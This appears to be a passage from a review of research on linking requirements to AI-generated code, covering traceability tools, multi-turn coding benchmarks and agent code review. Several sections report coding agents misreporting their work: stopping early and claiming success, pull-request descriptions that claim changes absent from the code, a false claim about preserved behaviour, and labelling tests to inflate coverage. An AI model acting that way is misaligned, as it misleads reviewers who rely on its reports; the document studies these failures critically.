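If `REQ_001_1_1` doesn't exist, the program doesn't compile. Python has no comparable compile step, so the original function would need an extra checking tool. A working implementation called Ariadne supports Java, C and C++. Schlathölter uses Ariadne to trace its own requirements but reports no measurements of how well it works.

The three designs react differently to later changes:

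| Change | Comment | Line map | Typed element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code moves within its file | Link moves too | Link points to the wrong lines | Link moves too |
| Someone misspells an identifier | A script can find it | A script can find it | Build fails |
| Someone deletes the requirement | A script can find it | A script can find it | Warnings, then the build fails |
| Someone rewords the requirement | No signal | No signal | Comparing dates may flag it |
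| Someone breaks the code but keeps the link | No signal | No signal | Comparing dates may flag it |

Schlathölter objects that comments are unverified text, so a misspelled identifier causes no error. A short script that looks for unknown identifiers catches this mistake, but developers can forget to run it, unlike the compiler.

A reworded requirement is harder to detect because its identifier stays the same. In Schlathölter's example, a requirement to check a sensor's range changes on 18 February to cover its unit as well. The code, last edited on 29 January, still compiles although it never checks units. ReqToCode compares the two dates and flags the link for review. It also flags links whose code changed after the requirement. Taken literally, these rules flag nearly every link, since either the requirement or the code always changed last. A usable version would also have to record when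 someone last reviewed the link.

Another option is to derive the identifier from the requirement's text, so that any new wording breaks the link. In *Introducing tripact*, le0c rejected this for a tool that links requirements to tests, because correcting a typo would disconnect the test. Storing a permanent identifier and a fingerprint of the text would keep the link and still show that the wording had changed. In *The Spec Growth Engine*, Grabowski (2026) proposes a stricter response, a gate that stops developers from merging code that has diverged from its specification.

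### Spec Kit and OpenSpec

Two widely available tools for working from specifications keep coarser links. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, which makes the specification the "shared source of truth" for a coding agent. The agent writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before any code, and uses the document from each phase in the next. An optional command checks whether these documents are consistent and complete, but GitHub recommends running it before the agent writes code, so it doesn't check the code itself.

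OpenSpec creates a folder for every change, with a proposal, requirements, a task list and, if needed, a design document. Its documentation advises committing the folder together with the code. A reviewer can then look up which commit added a line and read the requirements in the same commit. This narrows the search to one change, but that change may have many requirements.

Panda describes OpenSpec as a system with external files that map line ranges to requirements, like the second design above, but OpenSpec's quickstart doesn't list such a file among those the tool creates. The closest equivalent is an optional verification step, in which a model searches the code for each requirement, notes files and line ranges, and judges whether the code matches the intent. This step is link recovery and has the same weaknesses. It produces a report but doesn't block anything. It also starts from the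 requirements, so it could easily miss code that nobody asked for.

### Panda's comparison

Panda tested whether citations on every line are worth having. The experiment compared traceSDD, the same specification without citations in the code, Spec Kit and OpenSpec. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for 20 Python tasks and GLM-5-turbo for 50, with three separate sessions per task and condition, which makes 840 programs. The table shows how similar the programs from different sessions were, where 1 means identical text:

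| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| traceSDD without citations | 0.745 | 0.644 |
| traceSDD with citations | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| OpenSpec | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| Spec Kit | 0.460 | 0.434 |

Citations made the programs less similar for both models. The effect was largest on easy tasks and not statistically significant on hard tasks or large programs, which only the GLM study analyzed separately. Every program passed its functional tests, so there is no sign that citations made the code worse.

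Panda attributes the drop to the model's freedom to place citations differently in each session. But the citations are comments, and the comparison removed all comments first, so asking for citations must have changed the code itself. The model may arrange code differently when each line has to fit a requirement, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The second measure was how often an automatic check found unrequested code. Panda's protocol added three kinds to the programs:

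- functions that no requirement mentions
- imports of modules the program doesn't need
- unnecessary decorators, such as one that stores a function's results for reuse

The check collects the identifiers cited in a program and reports any that are missing from the specification. It found 86.4% of the additions in Claude's programs and 88.0% in GLM's, with no false alarms. The other three conditions scored 0%.

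These detection rates say little about how well the check would work in practice. By protocol, the added lines cited invented identifiers such as REQ-099.1.1, which is exactly what the check looks for. It missed additions only where the model had left out the citation. The 0% for the other conditions is also true by definition, because their code contains no identifiers to check. (The results also list 100% detection for each of the three kinds of addition, which is inconsistent with totals of 86.4% and 88.0%.)

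The misses probably came from the largest programs. In the Claude study, the check found everything on 15 of the 20 tasks, which is also the number of tasks that were single-file programs. Panda names four tasks with misses, on which detection was between 20% and 67%. These are the last four in the task list, which ends with the large multi-file programs. Panda recommends a second check for lines without a citation, which would catch these cases.

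In 210 programs without planted additions, neither model cited a requirement that didn't exist, so the check raised no false alarms. That is good for anyone who wants to use the citations, but it also suggests that the check would rarely find unrequested code in ordinary use. A model that adds an unnecessary function on its own will probably cite a real requirement that sounds related, or cite nothing.

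### Testing for real but wrong citations

Panda's check accepts any line that cites an existing requirement, whatever the line does. If the model added a function that writes every generated string to a log file and labeled it REQ-001.1.1, the check would accept it even though the label is wrong. Citations in prose answers can likewise point to a real source that is the wrong one.

An experiment could measure how often this happens and how well a reviewer catches it:

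1. Generate programs with citations in the usual way, and have people judge whether each citation is right.
2. In some copies, replace a correct citation with another requirement from the same specification. In others, add unrequested code that cites the most closely related requirement.
3. Have a reviewer, either a person or a model, judge every citation without knowing which ones changed.
4. Report the share of wrong citations the reviewer caught and the share of correct ones the reviewer rejected.

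Nobody seems to have published such a test for requirement citations in code. Step 1 alone would be useful, because it would give the error rate of citations in ordinary programs.

Schlathölter suggests having a language model look for suspicious links, which should be easier than finding links from scratch. In eTour, a model would check only the declared links (about 300 if they matched the reference list) instead of thousands of possible pairs. The critic that Banerjee and colleagues used could be a starting point, but it would need a stricter standard because it accepts files that merely refer to a requirement.

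### What a successful build establishes

If a program with typed links compiles, every requirement the code refers to exists. Schlathölter acknowledges that this doesn't show that the code meets those requirements. A developer could put `trace(REQ_001_1_2)` next to the line with `string.digits`, and the program would compile even though many of its strings contain no digit.

The compiler also can't detect a missing link. Code with an invalid reference fails to build, but code with no reference compiles normally. Schlathölter acknowledges this in the paper's discussion of limitations, but states elsewhere that code without a valid reference fails to build. A coverage report can list requirements with no linked code, but it doesn't show whether a developer forgot to write the code or only the link.

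Linking tests to requirements narrows the gap, because a test runs the code. NASA's software handbook requires links from requirements to verification for software classes A to D, but links from design to code only for classes A to C. Small tools can enforce similar rules. TDM, for example, reports requirements that no specification covers and specifications that no test verifies.

A linked test can still be too weak. In Schlathölter's sensor example, the test sends a value just above the upper limit and expects the program to reject it. A program that doesn't check the lower limit would pass, as would one that ignores units after the requirement has changed to include them.

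People or agents may also label an existing test just to make the coverage report look complete. gzkit, a tool for auditing development records, looks for this pattern. By default, it flags labels added within three commits or seven days of closing the requirement, unless the label was added with a new test file.

A more direct way to check a link and its test is to break the linked code on purpose. If we change `range(6)` to `range(8)`, the test for length should fail and the test for a repeated character should still pass. If the length test still passes, then the link points to the wrong line, the test is too weak, or other code enforces the same requirement. This is ablation applied to the program instead of the prompt. It only works if the test passed before the change. The test for a digit already fails on the string function, so removing `string.digits` wouldn't show whether that link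 is right.

### Linking code to prompts

Many projects have no numbered requirements, only the prompts that developers typed. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, proposes linking prompts to requirements, design decisions, outputs, tests and reviews. It leaves open which of these links would be worth maintaining.

Prompts also contain material that isn't a requirement. *The Prompt Triangle* (Chakraborty and Steghöfer, 2026) divides a prompt's contents into three parts: what the software should do and how well, general guidance on the solution, and specific constraints on the implementation. "At least one number" belongs to the first part, while "use Python's `random` module" belongs to the third. A reviewer who treats both as requirements might insist on the module even after a better one is available. The paper is a plan for a study of how prompts evolve and has no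 results yet.

Khval, Albu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracybot*, built a tool that links each line of AI-written code to the prompt that led to it. It works with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and stores its records in Git, the version control system:

1. Just before and just after the agent changes the code, the tool saves a hidden snapshot of the project. The difference between the two snapshots is the agent's own contribution.
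2. The tool stores the prompt with the snapshot. It includes earlier planning prompts, because the last prompt before a change may say little more than "go ahead".
3. When the developer commits the code, a note attached to the commit points to the snapshots.
4. In the editor, the developer can display which lines came from the agent and read the prompts behind them.

This record doesn't depend on the model citing anything, so the model can't forget or invent a link. But the link leads to a whole group of prompts, which may contain a dozen requirements. It shows only that the agent wrote the line after receiving those prompts, not which phrase, if any, influenced it.

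Later edits by people complicate attribution. Tracybot keeps crediting a line to the agent if the new version is similar enough to the old one, so that formatting changes don't erase the history. If a person changed `range(6)` to `range(8)`, Tracybot would probably still credit the line to the agent, even though that edit breaks a requirement. Khval and colleagues concluded that a fixed similarity threshold doesn't reliably identify the changes people consider significant.

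Seven people in a focus group and 24 survey respondents, most of them students, evaluated Tracybot. Participants generally liked the idea, and 71% of those surveyed found the interface intuitive. But they saw only a presentation or screenshots, so the results don't show whether the tool improves code reviews. Some worried that the stored prompts would take up too much space or that employers would use them to monitor developers.

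### One graph for requirements, design and code

Links can also guide a model while it is still writing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDev*, describe a system of five agents that build a program from a use case and record the links in a single graph:

1. The Requirement Refiner rewrites the use case in a standard form with complete sentences, so that "Check that" becomes "The system checks that".
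2. The Designer draws up the classes and the order in which they call each other.
3. The Developer writes the code, and the Tester writes and runs tests.
4. The Validator builds the graph. A language model links each step or condition of the use case to parts of the design, and a code parser links each part of the design to the file that implements it.
5. If a link is missing, the Validator asks the Designer or the Developer to correct the gap. There are at most three rounds of such corrections and five rounds of repairs after failed tests.

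Missing links are meant to reveal requirements that the code leaves out. In one eTour use case, a travel agency must log in before it can edit a cultural site. ChatDev, an older system of cooperating agents, wrote code that left out this condition.

Chen and colleagues compared TraceDev with ChatDev and MetaGPT, a similar system, on the 125 use cases of eTour and the school program SMOS. The table gives the percentage of test cases that the generated programs passed:

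| Project | Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT | TraceDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.4 | 18.7 | 53.6 |
| SMOS | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7 | 12.9 | 56.8 |
| eTour | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 47.2 |
| SMOS | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.8 | 16.0 | 44.8 |

TraceDev is clearly better than the other two, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the graph. Chen and colleagues tested what each agent contributes by removing one agent at a time on eTour with DeepSeek-V3.2. Without the Validator, the share of test cases whose function a language model judged to be present in the code fell from 54.8% to 39.9%. This suggests that the Validator helps find omissions. However, removing it also removes up to three rounds of feedback, and a reviewer without a graph might have found many of the same gaps. Without the Tester, the share of test cases passed fell from 47.2%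 to 13.9%, so running the code was essential even with the links.

Chen and colleagues don't measure how many of the graph's links are correct. They can't use eTour's reference list to check the links, because it refers to the original program's files and TraceDev writes new ones. They aim for a graph accurate enough to guide corrections, and they acknowledge that a wrong link can cause unnecessary changes. A wrong link can also hide an omission, because the Validator looks only for missing links.

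The graph is also coarse. Each code node is a whole file, and the tests aren't in the graph. For the string function, the requirement "at least one number" could link to a method called `generate` in the design, which could link to the file that contains it, so the Validator would find nothing missing.

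## Keeping the trace through a coding agent's many steps

TraceDev builds a program from a single use case, but developers usually make many requests of a coding agent, asking for more features and changing their minds as they try the results. Each time, the agent edits code it wrote earlier, and an edit can undo work that met an earlier requirement. The finished code doesn't show that this happened or why.

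Suppose an agent has fixed the string function so that every string contains a digit. The user then asks it to leave out characters that people confuse, such as 0 and O. The agent rewrites the function to use a new pool of characters and drops the check for a digit. A reviewer who compares this change with the latest request will find nothing wrong, because that request doesn't require a digit. To notice the mistake, the reviewer has to know that the earlier request still applies.

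Not every earlier requirement stays in force. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a task in which an agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it from version 5.1 to 5.5, one version at a time. Version 5.3 added a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some calculations, so an interpreter that kept the old results would be wrong. Over many rounds, a trace has to record which requirements still apply as well as where the code implements them.

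### How much earlier work agents lose

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 coding agents 26 tasks, each with 5 to 15 rounds of requests. Agents worked on the same files throughout a task. After each round, tests checked the new request and every earlier one still in force, and an agent that failed got no credit for the rest of the task. Each agent had four attempts, and a round counted as passed if any attempt passed it. The pass rate was 46.7% in round 1, 26.9% in round 3, 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10.

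Much of this fall could come from the scoring rule, since an agent can pass round 10 only after passing the nine before it. If 46.7% pass the first round and 82% of those remaining pass each later one, about 8% pass round 10. The later figures also cover fewer tasks, because some tasks end sooner.

Shen and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the agent starts each round from a reference solution to the earlier rounds. The pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, so the later requests weren't much harder in themselves. The researchers attribute much of the decline to the state of the agents' own code. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show how much of the decline this explains, because the main score also counts rounds an agent never reached as failures. In early rounds, the pass rate also varied with the type of request, from 43.2% for requests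 that added something to 25.0% for those that conflicted with an earlier requirement.

Studies that keep testing after a failure measure the loss more directly. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six older models solve 542 small Python tasks and then make seven changes to each program, such as checking inputs or storing results for reuse. They reran the original tests after every change. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs passed fewer of these tests at the end than at the start. For GPT-4o, the average share of tests passed fell from 90.2% to 72.4%.

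The researchers also examined 384 failures by hand. In 55.7% of them, the new code conflicted with an earlier requirement, often because a new check rejected inputs that the function was supposed to accept. The model had lost track of the earlier context in only 21.1%, so a longer memory would not prevent most of these failures.

Newer models lose fewer of the requirements they had already met, though they were tested on different tasks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 tasks in existing projects. Of the requirements the models met at one stage, 11.4% failed a later check. After being told of a failure, the models fully corrected only 15.4% of failed stages within two revisions.

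The models in that study completed 51.6% of tasks when they received the requirements in stages and 40.3% when they received them all at once, so this isn't a reason for developers to put everything into one long request. The staged version gave the models more turns to work in. It also left out any part of a request that the code already satisfied, so the models could infer something about their progress.

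Zeng and colleagues tested nine models on 69 longer tasks in which each step is a request that could take hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed every step in 18.5% of its attempts. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

A simple remedy is to rerun the tests for all earlier requirements after each change, which Ma and colleagues did automatically. If the new code passed fewer tests than the previous version, the model went back to the last version that had passed and tried once more. This raised the final share of tests passed from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. It was the only strategy that helped all six models; reminding the model of earlier requirements before each turn did not help them all. But Ma and colleagues used the same tests to trigger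 retries and to score the results, so the gain is likely to be smaller in a project with weaker tests.

### RepoTrace: pointing the agent to the right files

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoTrace*, looked at where agents made their edits in EvoCode-Bench. They describe two kinds of mistake.

In the first, the agent changes code that has little to do with the request. A user asked for a different way of undoing changes and for two new functions, `snapshot()` and `restore()`. The reference solution changed `pipeline.sh`. The agent instead rewrote `pipeline.py`, which passes many commands to the code that handles them. The rewrite left out the existing `validate()` command, which stopped working.

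In the second, the agent misses a file that also has to change. A user wanted an anomaly detector to report evidence for each anomaly, including up to five preceding values. The agent added the new field to the output but didn't update `detector.go`, which collects the values, so the program printed an empty field.

In failed rounds after the first, 55.16% of the source-file modifications (2,132 of 3,865) were to files that the reference solution didn't change. The share was only about a third in a sample of 30 failed rounds that Liu and colleagues used to check their method. They point out that the reference isn't the only valid solution. The percentage would also be more informative alongside the one for successful rounds, since an agent may often edit extra files without breaking anything.

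RepoTrace tries to prevent both mistakes with three steps before each round of editing:

1. Build a graph of the source files. An arrow from one file to another means that the first imports the second or seems to call something defined in it. RepoTrace ranks the files by how much other files depend on them and notes what has changed since the previous round.
2. Extract the likely targets. A language model reads the new request, the ranked files and a summary of earlier requests. It lists the files and functions that probably need to change, the behavior that must hold afterwards, and any earlier work that the change might affect.
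3. Add a message to the request. The message says which target files exist and which are new, lists files that depend on them, and repeats the earlier requests. It also tells the agent to keep existing behavior working and to build and test the result.

The second step is a form of link recovery, but the links only need to be good enough to guide the agent. The table gives the average percentage of rounds passed on EvoCode-Bench. Terminus-2 and Claude Code are harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands:

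| Model | Without RepoTrace | With RepoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus-2 | 14.1 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.2 | 36.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.9 | 11.4 |

The gains are large for two models, but switching DeepSeek from Terminus-2 to Claude Code helped more than adding RepoTrace to either agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of the message. The evidence in the table is mixed, because MiniMax-M3 had the highest starting score of the four models run outside Claude Code but gained less than five points.

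RepoTrace also reduced regressions. With DeepSeek in Terminus-2, it raised the average pass rate on tests from earlier rounds from 57.06% to 89.46%. Liu and colleagues call this a 56.78% reduction in regression errors, but 56.78% is the relative increase in the pass rate. The share of earlier tests that failed fell from 42.94% to 10.54%, a reduction of about 75%.

It is less clear which part of the message helps. In one task, the agent builds a command-line tool called JobForge. Round 6 added a `schedule` command and round 7 added a `critical` command. Without RepoTrace, the agent added `critical` but left the `schedule` command without the call that runs it. With RepoTrace, both commands worked. But the graph for round 7 contained 13 files and no arrows, so the list of dependent files was empty. The message also named the two files to edit and repeated the request for `schedule`, with an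 instruction to keep it working. These parts may have been enough.

The message also lists earlier requests as implemented, although RepoTrace saves each record before the agent starts work and never checks the outcome. If round 6 had failed, the message for round 7 would still have listed `schedule` as done. Adding the latest test result for each requirement would make the list more reliable.

### TraceCoder: recording the failure behind each change

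RepoTrace keeps a history of requests, but not of the reasons for individual edits. Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, built an agent that records those reasons in a database as it works:

1. One model writes a program, and the same model or another one writes tests for it.
2. The agent runs the tests. For each failure, the coding model reads the error, explains the cause and returns a corrected file.
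3. The software compares the old and new files. For each snippet that changed, it stores the failed test, the error message, the round and the model's explanation.
4. It keeps the old version of the snippet too, marked as disabled, so anyone can rebuild the program as it was after any round.
5. If any test failed, the agent adds more tests and repeats the process, up to a set number of rounds.

Each snippet has a key that sets its position in the file. A new key can always fit between two existing ones, just as there is always another decimal between 0.1 and 0.2. Inserting a line therefore leaves the other keys unchanged, which avoids the main weakness of links that use line numbers.

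In one example, a program prints the first N Fibonacci numbers. A test with N = −1 failed because the program gave no error message, so the agent added a check for negative numbers. Someone who later wonders why the check is there can look up the test and the round in which it failed.

However, the link leads to a test that a model wrote, not to a requirement. The user may never have asked for an error message. Some of the tests were also wrong, including one in the Fibonacci example that expected the wrong output for N = 0. If an agent changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test, the trace would clearly record the change even though it was a mistake.

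The recorded explanation can also be wrong. In an example about Roman numerals, a failed test for 3999 supposedly led to a change in a loop condition. But the program printed in the paper already converts 3999 correctly, and the new condition suggested in its comments would break the program. Alssadi and colleagues say their examples are only illustrations, but a database would store a mistaken explanation as easily as a correct one. The test's error message is more dependable because the software takes it from the test run without passing it through the model.

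The evaluation of TraceCoder used 30 small tasks, each a Python program in a single file, with a limit of six rounds. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both the code and the tests, it completed 20 tasks, and an average of 20.7% of snippets had a recorded failure. When Grok-3-beta wrote the code and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests, the share was 30.0% across all 30 tasks.

A higher share mainly shows how much code changed after a failed test, though Alssadi and colleagues treat it as a richer history. The large majority of snippets were right the first time, so they have no recorded reason. The correction step returns a whole file, so if the model renames a variable while fixing a bug, the database links the new name to the bug. The evaluation didn't measure how often the recorded reasons were correct or whether they helped anyone understand the code.

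### Descriptions that don't match the code

Most projects have no such database. When an agent finishes its work, it typically opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the project. The reviewer sees a diff (the lines added and removed), which doesn't explain why the agent made the changes, and a description written by the agent, which can be false.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. An automatic score flagged 406 of them (1.7%) as highly inconsistent with their descriptions. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

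They then classified 432 partly or fully inconsistent pull requests by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. The description left out significant changes in another 22.0%, and had only generic or unfinished text in 18.8%. False claims are easy to miss because the diff doesn't show missing changes, so a reviewer has to remember to look for them.

The 1.7% is a rough estimate. The score compares the description's length with the size of the change and checks whether the types of files mentioned were changed and whether the wording suits the kind of task. It doesn't analyze what the code does. In a comparison with human labels on 600 pull requests, about a quarter of the score's flags were wrong, and it missed 45% of the inconsistent pull requests. A description that says "every string contains a digit" could easily pass if the change is about the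 right size and in the right kind of file.

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues see this as a sign that false descriptions reduce trust. But some of the flagged pull requests may have been unfinished, since the paper advises reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers would reject an empty change whatever its description said.

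### Reviewing code with the trajectory

The agent's trajectory contains much of what the diff and the description leave out, including failed attempts, test results and the assumptions the agent stated. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the trajectory helps a reviewer find problems. Three combinations of model and agent software each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 implementations.

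Luo and colleagues needed a list of problems that a good reviewer should find. They had a model compare each implementation with a reference solution and write review comments about the differences, 882 in total. When they tried a similar procedure on 100 pull requests written by people, it recovered about 81% of the human reviewers' comments. In the main experiment, the reviewers were also AI agents: GPT-5.6 Sol in two different review tools. All of them could read the diff and the project's code. The table shows what else they received:

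| Additional information | Reference comments recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 23.03% |
| The full trajectory | 25.87% |
| The full trajectory, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.08% |
| The full trajectory, with instructions to select useful evidence first | 27.83% |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.03% |
| A map of questions linked to evidence in the trajectory | 30.35% |

Giving reviewers the full trajectory helped only a little, probably because they read about 10% of it. To make the map, the reviewer goes through the trajectory before looking at the code and writes down questions to investigate. For each question, the reviewer cites the step that prompted it and names a place in the code, a case that might fail and a check to run.

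One example concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. Developers can register a function, called a hook, to replace the default conversion for a particular type. The agent's task was to add a mode that keeps the valid fields of a faulty input and reports errors for the rest. In the trajectory, the agent said it would build a separate conversion path and that this "preserves custom hook behavior".

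The reviewer tested that claim by registering a hook that always returns an object with the value 999, whatever the input. The existing conversion returned 999, but the new one ignored the hook and returned 1, the value in the input. The agent's statement was false, but it was useful because it showed what to test. Without it, a reviewer might not have thought to question the result, which looked like a normal conversion.

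Some of the improvement in the table could come from knowing the requirements, because the trajectory contains the user's request and reviewers who received only the diff didn't see it. A fairer comparison would give every reviewer the request. The map does seem to add more than the request, since nearly 99% of its questions cited something besides the request.

Luo and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. But reviewers found more problems with the map without writing many more comments (about 1,990, compared with 1,950 with the diff alone). The map's advantage was largest for problems that caused an implementation to fail its tests. The share of these recovered rose from 22.9% to 40.4%, although there were only 51 comments about such problems.

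The map cost $1.13 to $2.06 per review, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the diff alone. Giving the reviewer only the messages cost $0.45 to $0.60 and achieved most of the gain, so it is a sensible default. The map makes more sense for changes where a missed fault would have serious consequences.

### Which questions a trajectory can answer

People who review code want to know more than whether it has faults. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, collected 11 kinds of information that reviewers look for and assessed whether a trajectory contains them. The table covers most of them:

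| Reviewer's question | Evidence in the trajectory | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent, model and prompt produced this? | The recorded settings and task | Directly |
| Why did the agent do it this way? | Its stated reasons before each edit | Partly |
| Was the change necessary? | Whether it saw a failure before the first edit | Partly |
| Did it try alternatives? | Edits that it undid | Partly |
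| Does the code work? | Checks after the last edit and their results | Partly |
| What else might break? | Whether it searched for other uses of the code it edited | Partly |
| Does the description match the change? | The agent's final claims compared with recorded actions | Partly |
| Should this be several separate changes? | Groups of edits that served different goals | Partly |
| Who has the expertise to judge it? | None | No |

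The reviewer still has to interpret the evidence. For example, the trajectory can show that an agent found 12 other uses of a function but opened only two. The reviewer then knows to look at the other ten, though the trajectory doesn't prove that the change broke any of them.

Estes and colleagues argue that a summary for reviewers must separate the agent's claims from its tools' output. Tool output is better evidence of what happened, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision. Suppose an agent runs the original string function once, sees `a7kk2Q` and writes "All three requirements verified." The record shows only that this one string met them.

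Even when a test passes, Estes and colleagues want the summary to include whether the test belonged to the project or was written by the agent, and whether the agent changed it between runs. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass.

The proposed tool would extract the summary with fixed rules. It would number every step, sort the steps into types such as searches, edits and test runs, and record failed tests and error codes. Each item in the summary would cite the steps it came from, and a checker would confirm that those steps exist and contain the quoted text. The checker could catch an invented test run but not a false explanation, because an agent's mistaken claim would appear in the trajectory as quoted. The tool would also have to remove passwords and other private information before posting anything to a pull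 request.

Estes and colleagues haven't yet tested these summaries with reviewers. They plan to compare the summaries with the diff alone and with the raw trajectory, mainly by measuring how often reviewers approve incorrect changes.
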